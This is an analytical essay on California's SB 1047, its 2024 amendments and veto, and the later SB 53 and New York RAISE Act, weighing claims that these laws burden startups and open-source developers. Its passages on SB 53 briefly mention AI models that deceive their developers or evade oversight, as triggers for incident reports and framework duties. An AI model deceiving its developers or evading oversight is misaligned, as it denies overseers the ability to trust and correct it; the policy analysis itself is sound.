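The dispute was over whom "a person" meant in the shutdown requirement. Open-weight developers read it as any person. On that reading, a company that meant to publish its model's parameters could not have complied, because nobody can switch off every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Hobbyists would then have had to accept models with a remote off switch or do without. Supporters read "a person" as the developer. They argued that if the drafters had meant every copy in the world, they would not have needed to mention custody or control.

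The supporters' reading fits the sentence as a whole better. But the critics could point to the bill's definition of "person" as any individual, company or other private group, which meant that almost every copy was in some person's possession. A developer about to spend $100 million would want more certainty than a likely win in court. The objection was sound as a criticism of the drafting, and the wording was easy to fix.

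The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's work in an emergency. This applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so it did not cover university machines. A startup could have been affected as a customer. Anyone renting enough computing on such a cluster to train a covered model would have had to give the operator proof of identity, payment details and a business purpose, which is about as much trouble as opening a bank account.

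### What changed in June

On 20 May Wiener wrote that he had met people from startups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. He announced the main changes at a town hall soon after. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said there, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two amended versions from June, dated the 5th and the 20th. The first contained Wiener's own changes and appears in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The second followed a hearing on 18 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared by committee staff for that hearing, includes the new wording and the staff's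 reasons for it.

| Provision | 16 May | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or performance similar to such a model of 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | The same, but from 2027 a regulator could change the number of operations |
| When responsibility passes to someone who modifies a model | Never | After fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original computing | After fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, a number the regulator could change from 2027 |
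| Copies a developer must be able to shut down | Those held by "a person" | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under an open licence | The developer's own, including modified copies it controls |
| Limited duty exemption | Yes | Yes | No |

The amended bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for rented computing, and the dollar threshold would rise with inflation from 2026. If chips became cheaper, the amended bill would cover fewer models over time, whereas the May text would have covered more. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, regretted the change for that reason. He thought the price of 10^26 operations would probably fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. He cited rough estimates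 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

Chip rents did not fall far enough for the dollar threshold to make much difference. On the assumptions used earlier, it matters only when an H100 rents for less than about $1.44 an hour, and the lowest price in the earlier table is $1.70. Up to late 2026, requiring a model to exceed both thresholds would therefore have exempted hardly anyone whom the 10^26 threshold had not already exempted. The dollar threshold was valuable to startups because only the legislature could lower it, whereas the regulator could lower the number of operations, so a startup training a new model for $10 million could plan on being exempt.

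Removing the performance test made most of the practical difference. The bill would no longer gradually extend to cheaper models, and developers could tell before training whether they had to comply. The change also helped large companies, since one that used better algorithms to match a 10^26-operation model with fewer operations now had no duties either. Because the bill's test applied to models rather than companies, it could not exempt a startup without also exempting a large company with a similar model. Later laws with revenue thresholds can make that distinction.

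The amended bill limited the original developer's responsibility for a model that others fine-tuned. Mowshowitz had proposed such a limit and called its absence the biggest problem with the earlier text. The first version set the limit at 25% of the computing used to train the original model, so it grew with the model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, someone would have had to spend about $350 million on fine-tuning, with computing at $2 an hour, before taking over responsibility. A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations reduced that to about $42 million. The move to a fixed threshold therefore helped Meta more than it helped the companies that built on Meta's models.

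It also left a gap in the protection for small developers. The analysis for the June hearing said that the bill affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That was true of the original model, but the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar minimum, so a company that spent $42 million on fine-tuning could take on the full duties. From 2027 the regulator could also lower the threshold. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have cost $1.4 million to reach, which many startups could afford. The regulator had to follow the scientific evidence and consult academics and open-source developers, but the committee's analysis suggested that the evidence would favor a lower threshold.

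The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the new threshold was probably too high. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The company said a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. The original developer would be responsible for every change between that amount and nearly a third of a 10^26-operation training run. The committee's analysis concluded, "It is not clear that this is possible." Open-weight developers had been making the same complaint. The amendment dealt with the absurd cases but not the ordinary ones, such as someone stripping out a model's safeguards over a weekend, so concern about the supply of open models largely remained after June.

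The shutdown duty in the 5 June text did not cover copies that people had obtained under a licence open to all, but the wording was so tangled that the Chamber of Commerce complained it was hard to interpret. The 20 June version applied the duty to copies and modified versions only if the developer controlled them. This met the objection in full, but it also meant that nobody would be able to recall an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

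The committee accepted the Chamber's point that developers could not judge a model before it existed, and removed the exemption for models shown to be harmless. Every developer of a covered model now had to meet all of the bill's requirements and, from 2028, pass an outside audit before release. Most startups lost nothing, because the cost threshold protected them better than the exemption had. But a large company could no longer use the exemption for an open model, which gave it one more reason not to release the model's parameters.

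In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), written in mid-June, Howard argued that the bill's actual effect was still very different from what Wiener seemed to intend. The Chamber of Commerce said the 5 June changes took "important steps" for open source, but still warned of "the impact on startups". By then the bill placed no duties on a startup that spent less than $100 million on a new model, so the warning made sense only if it was about the supply of models from larger companies.

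The positions registered for the June hearing show little support for that warning among small AI companies. The bill's opponents were mostly trade associations, including the National Federation of Independent Business and a group for petrol stations and convenience stores. Small AI companies such as Elicit and Depict.ai were listed as supporters of the bill. Few startups ever register a view on a bill, so the list is weak evidence of what most of them thought. The day after the hearing, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), which acknowledged the cost threshold but still objected that developers would be liable for what others did with their models.

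## June to September 2024: the campaign against SB 1047 after small developers were exempted

By the time the campaign against SB 1047 reached its height, the bill no longer placed duties on small developers who trained new models. Since 5 June it had covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Legislators kept that test when they amended the bill again on 20 June, on 3 July and in August. Opponents kept writing to Sacramento about startups, students and open-source programmers until Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

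### Y Combinator and the threat of jail

Y Combinator, the startup incubator behind Airbnb and DoorDash, publicly opposed the bill on 21 June, a day after the amended text appeared. More than 140 founders of AI startups had signed its letter, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), while CalMatters counted more than 130. Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and told Politico that it was put together in less than 48 hours.

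The founders' most repeated claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It rested on a provision that required a senior officer of any company with a covered model to sign a yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the catastrophic harm the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent it. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explained that a person commits perjury in California only by stating as true something they know to be false. An officer who simply failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, and a startup without a covered model had no certificate to sign. The claim was therefore false under both the 20 June text and the previous version.

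Other opponents continued to warn of legal risks to developers. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison, and that developers would have to imagine every harm anyone might do with their model. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* predicted that some developers would need expensive lawyers, but added that relying on expert advice would help show they had not meant to lie.

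The venture firm a16z later made a better version of the perjury argument. It conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to swear to judgements about risks that nobody knows how to measure. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificate expensive and useless. The complaint is reasonable, and Brookings noted a related worry about an ambitious prosecutor. The officers exposed to this risk, however, would have worked at companies that had spent more than $100 million on a model or done a very large amount of fine-tuning.

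Y Combinator's letter also argued more broadly that responsibility for misuse should fall on the people who misuse a model instead of its developers, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Two days earlier, Midha, a partner at a16z, had asked for "zero liability at the model layer". Such a rule would have directly benefited OpenAI, Google and Meta, because the bill's duties would have fallen on them. Founders who built on other companies' models might have gained a little if the rule encouraged those companies to release more of them.

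Midha knew about the $100 million threshold and argued that it was unworkable, asking whether it included researchers' salaries, data purchases or earlier training runs. The bill's text in print that day counted only the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices, which excluded salaries and data. It was less clear about failed runs, but a startup spending $10 million in total would be below the threshold either way.

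### Wiener's reply of 1 July

Senator Wiener answered both firms in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He explained that honest mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although his office had approached Y Combinator in 2023, before he introduced it.

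His account of the startups' position was right for anyone training a new model, but he oversold the bill in two places. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text was less restrictive. Several remedies required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could also seek a fine, and until August, according to Brookings, the bill allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm occurred.

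Wiener also called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what developers already faced under ordinary negligence law. The bill's liability was narrower on its own, since only the attorney general could sue. But the June text added its duties to those in existing law, so a covered developer would have faced both kinds of liability, and a16z was right to say that the bill created liability.

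The firm's own account of existing law was weaker. It argued that contracts with users already protect software developers from most negligence claims over purely economic loss. But the bill addressed mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure. Victims of a biological weapon would not have agreed to any terms of service, and their losses would not be purely economic.

### a16z's three routes to a startup

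In its formal reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would apply to startups despite the threshold. It claimed that startups already spent enough to be covered, that modifying a covered model would bring them under the law, and that the number of covered models would grow quickly.

a16z wrote that even early-stage startups have training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold" of $100 million, citing the many startups that had received well over $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of computing to train one model, while investors' money also pays for salaries, failed experiments, the next model and the servers that run the product. Mistral, for example, had raised more than twenty times what it spent on training Mistral Large.

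In a letter to legislators sent four days after a16z's, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) said that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is an average of about $38 million each, and a few giants such as OpenAI pull the average up. The typical startup had therefore raised less than half the cost of a single covered training run.

Some companies that call themselves startups could afford such a run. Elon Musk's xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. The firm seems to have had such companies in mind when it remarked that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, because it cited an article about OpenAI's losses. The bill would have covered companies of that kind, as its author intended. Musk publicly supported the bill on 26 August.

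The argument about modified models was partly right. a16z wrote that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". Brookings lists this sentence among the misrepresentations, but on 2 August the bill still set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Most startups could not have afforded that much computing, though the regulator would have been able to lower the threshold from 2027.

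a16z then went much further. It said there was no threshold of any kind for "covered model derivatives", and that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would therefore be subject to the law. The definitions in the bill lead to the opposite conclusion. A derivative could be "an unmodified copy of a covered model", a copy with a modest amount of fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. The definition needed no minimum because making a derivative gave nobody any duties.

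Those duties fell on a "developer". Under the June text, that meant whoever first trained a covered model, whether they built it from scratch or fine-tuned an existing covered model with more computing than the threshold allowed. A student who spent $2 on fine-tuning would have made a derivative without becoming a developer, and the duties would have stayed with the company that trained the original. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, quotes a definition with the same structure from the final bill. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that someone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing has no obligations.

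That arrangement could have supported a stronger argument, that Meta might stop publishing models if it were held responsible for other people's modifications. a16z left this argument out of its section on open source, where it complained instead that an advisory committee might issue guidelines that courts could later treat as a standard of reasonable conduct.

By mid-2024, a16z wrote, at least three models had been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, whereas none had been 16 months earlier. It forecast that, because the computing used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", and it called it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

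a16z's count of covered models used the wrong threshold. The bill's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but the three models on a16z's list (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) had used that much computing in their original training. None of them was known to have passed 10^26 operations, the threshold for original training, so the number that a16z expected to triple was, as far as anyone knew, zero. a16z also appealed to Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to get cheaper for the same performance, but cheaper chips would have taken models out of the bill, which exempted training runs that cost less than $100 million. The forecast could have come true only if many startups had started spending more than that on a single model.

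Andreessen Horowitz warned that rivals could use public records requests to obtain the confidential safety documents that companies would have to file. The final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests. The firm also pointed out that a startup might lose its product overnight if a court shut down the model it was built on. This indirect risk was real, but a court could order a shutdown only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. In those cases, the startup's customers would have had other reasons to want the model shut down.

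### Fei-Fei Li and the universities

Li's August op-ed in *Fortune* reached people who would have discounted a letter from investors. She argued that the bill would hurt young programmers, academic researchers and the open-source community. The bill's text supported this claim to a different degree for each group.

Her concern for programmers had the least support. Brookings quotes her as writing that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to "predict every possible use of their model". No new programmer was going to train a covered model, and even a company that did would have had to provide only "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

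Li objected that the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", would devastate the open-source community, whose members download models and run them on their own machines. The June amendments appeared to settle this by applying the duty to derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them. But the duty also applied to "a covered model", with no condition about control, so a16z concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down the original model wherever it was.

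Brookings, which otherwise faulted the bill's opponents, conceded that the wording was ambiguous and declined to call Li's claim a plain misrepresentation. The narrower reading is more natural, since any downloaded file is a copy and therefore a derivative. But a company about to publish a model shouldn't have to rely on that inference. On 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren, another critic, that the bill was already "clear" on the point. He was too confident, and later that month the legislature added the words "controlled by a developer".

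Li's concern for academics was the strongest of the three because it applied even if universities had no duties under the bill. Academics study and adapt models that large companies publish, and they would suffer if those companies stopped. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company had been careless in publishing a dangerous model without restrictions. Brookings replied that this mattered only if ordinary negligence law didn't already require the same care. That reply is partly right, but a duty to test the model before release, enforced by a state official, would have exposed Meta to more legal risk than existing law did.

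Li did not tell her readers that a16z had invested in her company, World Labs, which was worth about $1 billion. Lovely pointed out the omission in *Lies and deception*, an attack on a16z's campaign. Li should have disclosed the investment, because the firm was leading the opposition to the bill. But the investment doesn't show that she wrote in bad faith. She had spent years pressing for public computing for universities, and the next year she helped lead a report for Newsom that argued for well-chosen thresholds.

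Researchers at Caltech argued in their own letter that it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee that a model could do no catastrophic harm. They were right, since no test can rule out every dangerous use of a language model, but the bill at the time required reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. Brookings suspects that this misreading helped get the standard replaced in August.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made a more careful academic argument. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he agreed with the bill's aim of making developers accountable. But he pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that science depends on them. The bill had no exemption for research. Its definition of a "person" left out government bodies, so a public university arguably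 had no duties, but a private university and any "group of persons acting in concert" did. No such group was close to spending $100 million on a model. Jernite's point would have justified a short exemption for non-commercial research, which would barely have weakened the bill.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. CalMatters reported that three of the six best open models were already Chinese. The bill failed, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway, so SB 1047 can't have decided which country led.

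Academics were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, endorsed the bill, and student groups at Harvard and MIT were on its list of supporters. So were several small AI companies besides Elicit and Depict.ai. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a joint letter in which "labs, startups, and other entities" argued that the bill would make the largest systems safer while keeping California in the lead. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic later backed it, according to Lovely. These endorsements suggest that Y Combinator didn't speak for all small developers, though they don't show that the bill was harmless to them.

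### Trade groups and old wording

In its letter of 6 August, NVCA objected to the requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This was a fair criticism of the early drafts, in which that phrase was the weakest, but Wiener had replaced it on 5 June. NVCA also placed the new regulator in the Department of Technology, although the June amendments had changed this. Its more general point, that paperwork weighs most on small teams, is true of fixed costs but didn't apply to teams the bill exempted from the paperwork.

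The Chamber of Progress also relied on the older "hazardous capability" test on its undated campaign page. It repeated its complaint that the bill favoured large companies by regulating derivative models less strictly. That complaint became much weaker once the cost threshold exempted startups that trained their own models.

Engine, the startup lobbying group, had read a more recent version of the bill. Engine (2024) granted that the bill would cover only a very small handful of developers if it were in force that day, but argued that it would harm startups indirectly. Startups benefit, it said, when many companies compete to develop models and some publish them. If the law discouraged either, startups would pay more for worse models. The argument is coherent, and exempting startups would not address it. Engine also praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, though it wanted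 to create one through different legislation.

Engine's claims about the thresholds were less convincing. It predicted that regulators would either raise them as technology advanced or lower them to cover more companies. Raising them would have exempted companies, and no regulator could lower the $100 million threshold. Engine also complained that developers had to certify a model's safety before training it. By August, the bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training, but the certificate was not due until after release. Engine sought no amendments on these points and asked legislators to reject the bill.

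Other groups focused on the supply of open models. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* admitted that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted a gradual end to open models near the frontier. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had founded, said the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on closed ones. The strength of this argument depended largely on what Meta would do.

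### What the largest developers asked for

Meta responded in a June letter to Wiener, signed by Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer. According to CalMatters, the company argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models like Llama because developers would fear being held responsible for what others did with them.

Of the four companies' letters, Meta's made the most credible case that the bill would hurt small developers. Meta argued that it might stop publishing its models because the bill would make it responsible for what happened to them after release. Meta knew its own plans best, but it was not neutral, and its prediction was also a threat. The obvious remedy was to reduce Meta's responsibility, but then either nobody or the startup that modified a model would be responsible for the modified copy. Startups had reason to dislike the second outcome even more than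 the bill.

Google warned that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". In a late August letter to Wiener, OpenAI also raised concerns about the state's economy and said that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave. It wanted Congress to set the rules for frontier models instead, which in 2024 meant no binding rules for the time being. A federal standard would spare a startup operating nationally from following fifty state laws, but SB 1047 imposed no requirements on such a startup.

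Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter. CalMatters found that Microsoft, Meta and Google had said little about the bill's protections for employees who report dangers inside AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill partly because of those protections.

OpenAI, whose models were the bill's main target, had little need to speak for small developers because other opponents already had. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she opposed the bill in August, and said that California should help small entrepreneurs and academia, rather than big tech, dominate AI. OpenAI's letter followed within days and cited Pelosi's opposition, as Lovely observed. An argument about students and young programmers thus came to support OpenAI's case.

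### The August amendments

The legislature made its last large set of changes to the bill in August, many of them suggested by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and openly asked for changes to duties it would have to carry out itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists the amendments. The table sorts the main ones by whom they helped most directly.

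| Change in August | Who gained most directly |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuners take on duties only above $10 million of computing, as well as 3 × 10^25 operations | Startups that fine-tune covered models |
| Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold only if one developer does all of it | Open-source projects with many contributors |
| The shutdown duty applies only to models the developer controls | Developers of open-weight models |
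| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Developers of covered models |
| Civil liability for false statements replaces perjury | Executives at those developers |
| Most fines require harm or an imminent threat | Developers of covered models |
| The Frontier Model Division disappears, and an existing agency takes over some of its work | Developers of covered models |
| The duty to charge customers uniform prices disappears | Developers of covered models and large cloud companies |
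| Developers must publish their safety protocols, with redactions | The public |

Most of the relief went to companies with covered models, partly because they had nearly all the duties. But one deletion may have hurt small firms. The June text had required developers of covered models to publish a uniform price list and barred them from unlawful discrimination in price or access. A startup that competed with its own supplier might have valued that protection, although uniform prices could also have ended discounts for startups. Neither Engine nor Andreessen Horowitz had mentioned the provision in their letters.

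The amendment that helped small developers most was the $10 million threshold for modifying a covered model. It made no difference at first, because the bill also set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $40 million at $2 per chip-hour. But after 2027 the regulator could lower the number of operations and not the sum of money. At that rental price, lowering the number below about 7 × 10^24 would have had no further effect, because modifications that small cost less than $10 million. The regulator might therefore have extended the bill to more companies that could spend over $10 million on modifying a covered model, but not to a university laboratory or a hobbyist.

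Mowshowitz expected the dollar thresholds to matter much sooner. He was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. At H100 rental prices in late November 2026, that much computation still cost about $200 million.

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Y Combinator and a16z remained opposed, although the amendments had removed the perjury provision and also exempted fine-tuners who spent less than a set amount.

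### Newsom's veto

In mid-September Newsom said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open source. But as Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, his main complaint in the veto message of 29 September was that the bill covered too few models. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.

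The governor gave the bill's exclusive focus on the largest models as a reason to reject it, and he had a point. The Biden order had used a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, for much the same reason. But a law that met this objection would have had to cover smaller models and therefore some smaller developers. Opponents had argued for four months that the bill would burden small developers, and Wiener had raised its thresholds to prevent that.

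Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was risky. His objection suggested regulating uses of AI, as a16z and Y Combinator had wanted, which would have reduced the burden on the largest developers. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The veto spared the few companies likely to train a covered model from testing duties, audits and fines. Startups and universities kept their access to open models, which the bill might or might not have reduced. They also lost CalCompute, a planned cluster meant to give them their own computing power.

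## 2025 to early 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the move to revenue thresholds

After the veto, Senator Wiener wrote a much narrower bill, SB 53. It required the developers of the largest models to publish how they handled catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it did not require them to be able to shut their models down or ban them from releasing a dangerous one. Meanwhile, New York's legislature was working on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which stayed closer to SB 1047. Both states eventually limited most duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

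Unlike SB 1047's thresholds, a revenue threshold separates a startup from a large company with a similar model. This distinction mattered to only a few companies, because a startup that never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or never spent $100 million on computing, was unlikely to be affected by either bill.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains that the bill's text of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. The term covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The attorney general could have rewritten the definition from 2027, but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". Covering a small developer, however dangerous its models, would have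 required a new law.

The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies". That was nearly true, since few startups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but one with rich investors and no product might. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example of a company doing very large training runs without revenue. Safe Superintelligence would have had the same duties as Google under the July text if it had passed 10^26 operations.

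The committee's staff accepted that there was a problem and proposed a second condition, yearly revenue above $100 million, to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups". Wiener agreed. Anthropic had suggested the same figure nine days earlier in a transparency proposal. Critics had long suspected the big laboratories of wanting rules in order to burden their rivals, but Anthropic was proposing to exempt the small ones. It gave up little, since hardly any of them could afford to train a model large enough to meet the first condition.

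The version of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created two tiers. Developers above 10^26 operations became "frontier developers" with a few light duties, and those also above the revenue threshold became "large frontier developers" with many more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the new threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

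The September text, part of a round of concessions, eased the rules for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million but made them slightly stricter for frontier developers with less than $100 million. Under the July amendments, these smaller developers had no duties, whatever they trained. The September text gave them the duties of the lower tier.

Several other concessions helped only companies above the old revenue threshold. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. This last change did little for small developers, because the attorney general could not have extended the law to them without new legislation.

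The revenue test counts a company's revenue from the previous calendar year plus that of its affiliates, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines to include companies under common control. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X, so xAI can't qualify as a small company on its own sales alone. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so a startup can raise billions of dollars from venture funds and stay in the lower tier until its revenue passes the threshold.

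### What a startup above 10^26 operations must still do

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. The table compares the duties of the two tiers.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, a short one | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
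| Tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its own safety framework |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish, follow and yearly review a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
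| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The short report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most developers already publish a model card, a document describing a new model, which counts as the report if it contains these items. A startup could write the report in an afternoon.

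An incident report might take longer, but few companies would file one. Developers must report when someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model or an outsider tampered with it, and when a catastrophic risk causes harm. They must also report a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must also give its safety employees a yearly notice of their rights.

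These duties impose almost none of the fixed costs that burden small firms under a law like Sarbanes-Oxley. They require about an afternoon of paperwork from a company that has just spent over $100 million on one training run, and the law's civil penalty doesn't apply if the company fails to comply.

Companies with more than $500 million in revenue have additional duties, including writing a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, among them how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft and what it does about models that evade oversight. Some French firms stop at 49 workers to avoid the duties that come with the fiftieth, but an AI company seems unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework.

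### The objections before and after the exemptions

In a letter opposing the July text, the Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill's safety protocols would be "a heavy administrative burden" for startups. This was a fair objection for the few startups that might train a model above 10^26 operations before earning much. The group also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold, which was not in the committee's summary of the July text. It may have carried the complaint over from an earlier version.

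The July and September amendments removed those protocols for any company with $500 million or less in revenue. The Chamber of Progress was still listed as an opponent on 11 September, but the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce warned of SB 1047's "impact on startups". In 2025 it led a coalition of trade groups that objected to SB 53's exemption, complaining that the bill focused on large developers "to the exclusion of other developers" whose models might be just as dangerous. The coalition offered DeepSeek as evidence and accurately cited Bommasani and colleagues, who had used the same example.

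DeepSeek was a poor example for an attack on the revenue test. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the compute threshold, so SB 53 would have missed V3 even if it had ignored revenue. By September the coalition also had the scope wrong. It wrote that the bill applied to models above the threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooked the lower tier. (Transformer made the same slip in October and corrected it.)

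The coalition wanted duties to depend on a model's risk. That rule would have covered more small developers, so the trade groups were very unlikely to be representing those developers. The groups' more specific requests included 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, and under the September text only large frontier developers could be fined.

Anthropic, by contrast, cited small companies as a reason to support SB 53, praising its exemptions for businesses that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Elicit and Depict.ai, the small AI companies that had backed SB 1047, also backed SB 53. The University of California did too, even though the bill had no exemption for academics. The university had its own reason, since SB 53 revived the plan for the CalCompute cluster, with a preference for placing it at the university.

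Opponents kept making the argument after Newsom signed SB 53. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, Vanessa Day (2025), who runs the a16z-backed lobbying group American Innovators Network, warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws would disproportionately burden "Little Tech". She contrasted Big Tech with innovators in "small labs and garages", but did not mention that SB 53 applies only above 10^26 operations or that most of it applies only above $500 million in revenue.

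If all 50 states copied SB 53, a garage startup would still have no duties under those laws. The worry about a patchwork of state laws is more reasonable for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which might have to learn several laws with different deadlines and definitions. It would also be reasonable for ordinary startups if another state set a much lower threshold. Neither possibility shows that California "got AI regulation all wrong".

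### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed it in June. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, so for the next six months opponents directed the startup argument at Governor Kathy Hochul.

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed duties only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one "frontier model" and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a smaller model distilled from such a model for more than $5 million.

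A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep detailed records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

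The bill did not use revenue to decide which developers it covered, so, as Transformer pointed out, it would have applied to laboratories that spend heavily and sell nothing. Most of SB 53 does not cover such laboratories. Someone who worries about dangerous models would count the wider coverage in the bill's favour, but an investor in one of these laboratories would not.

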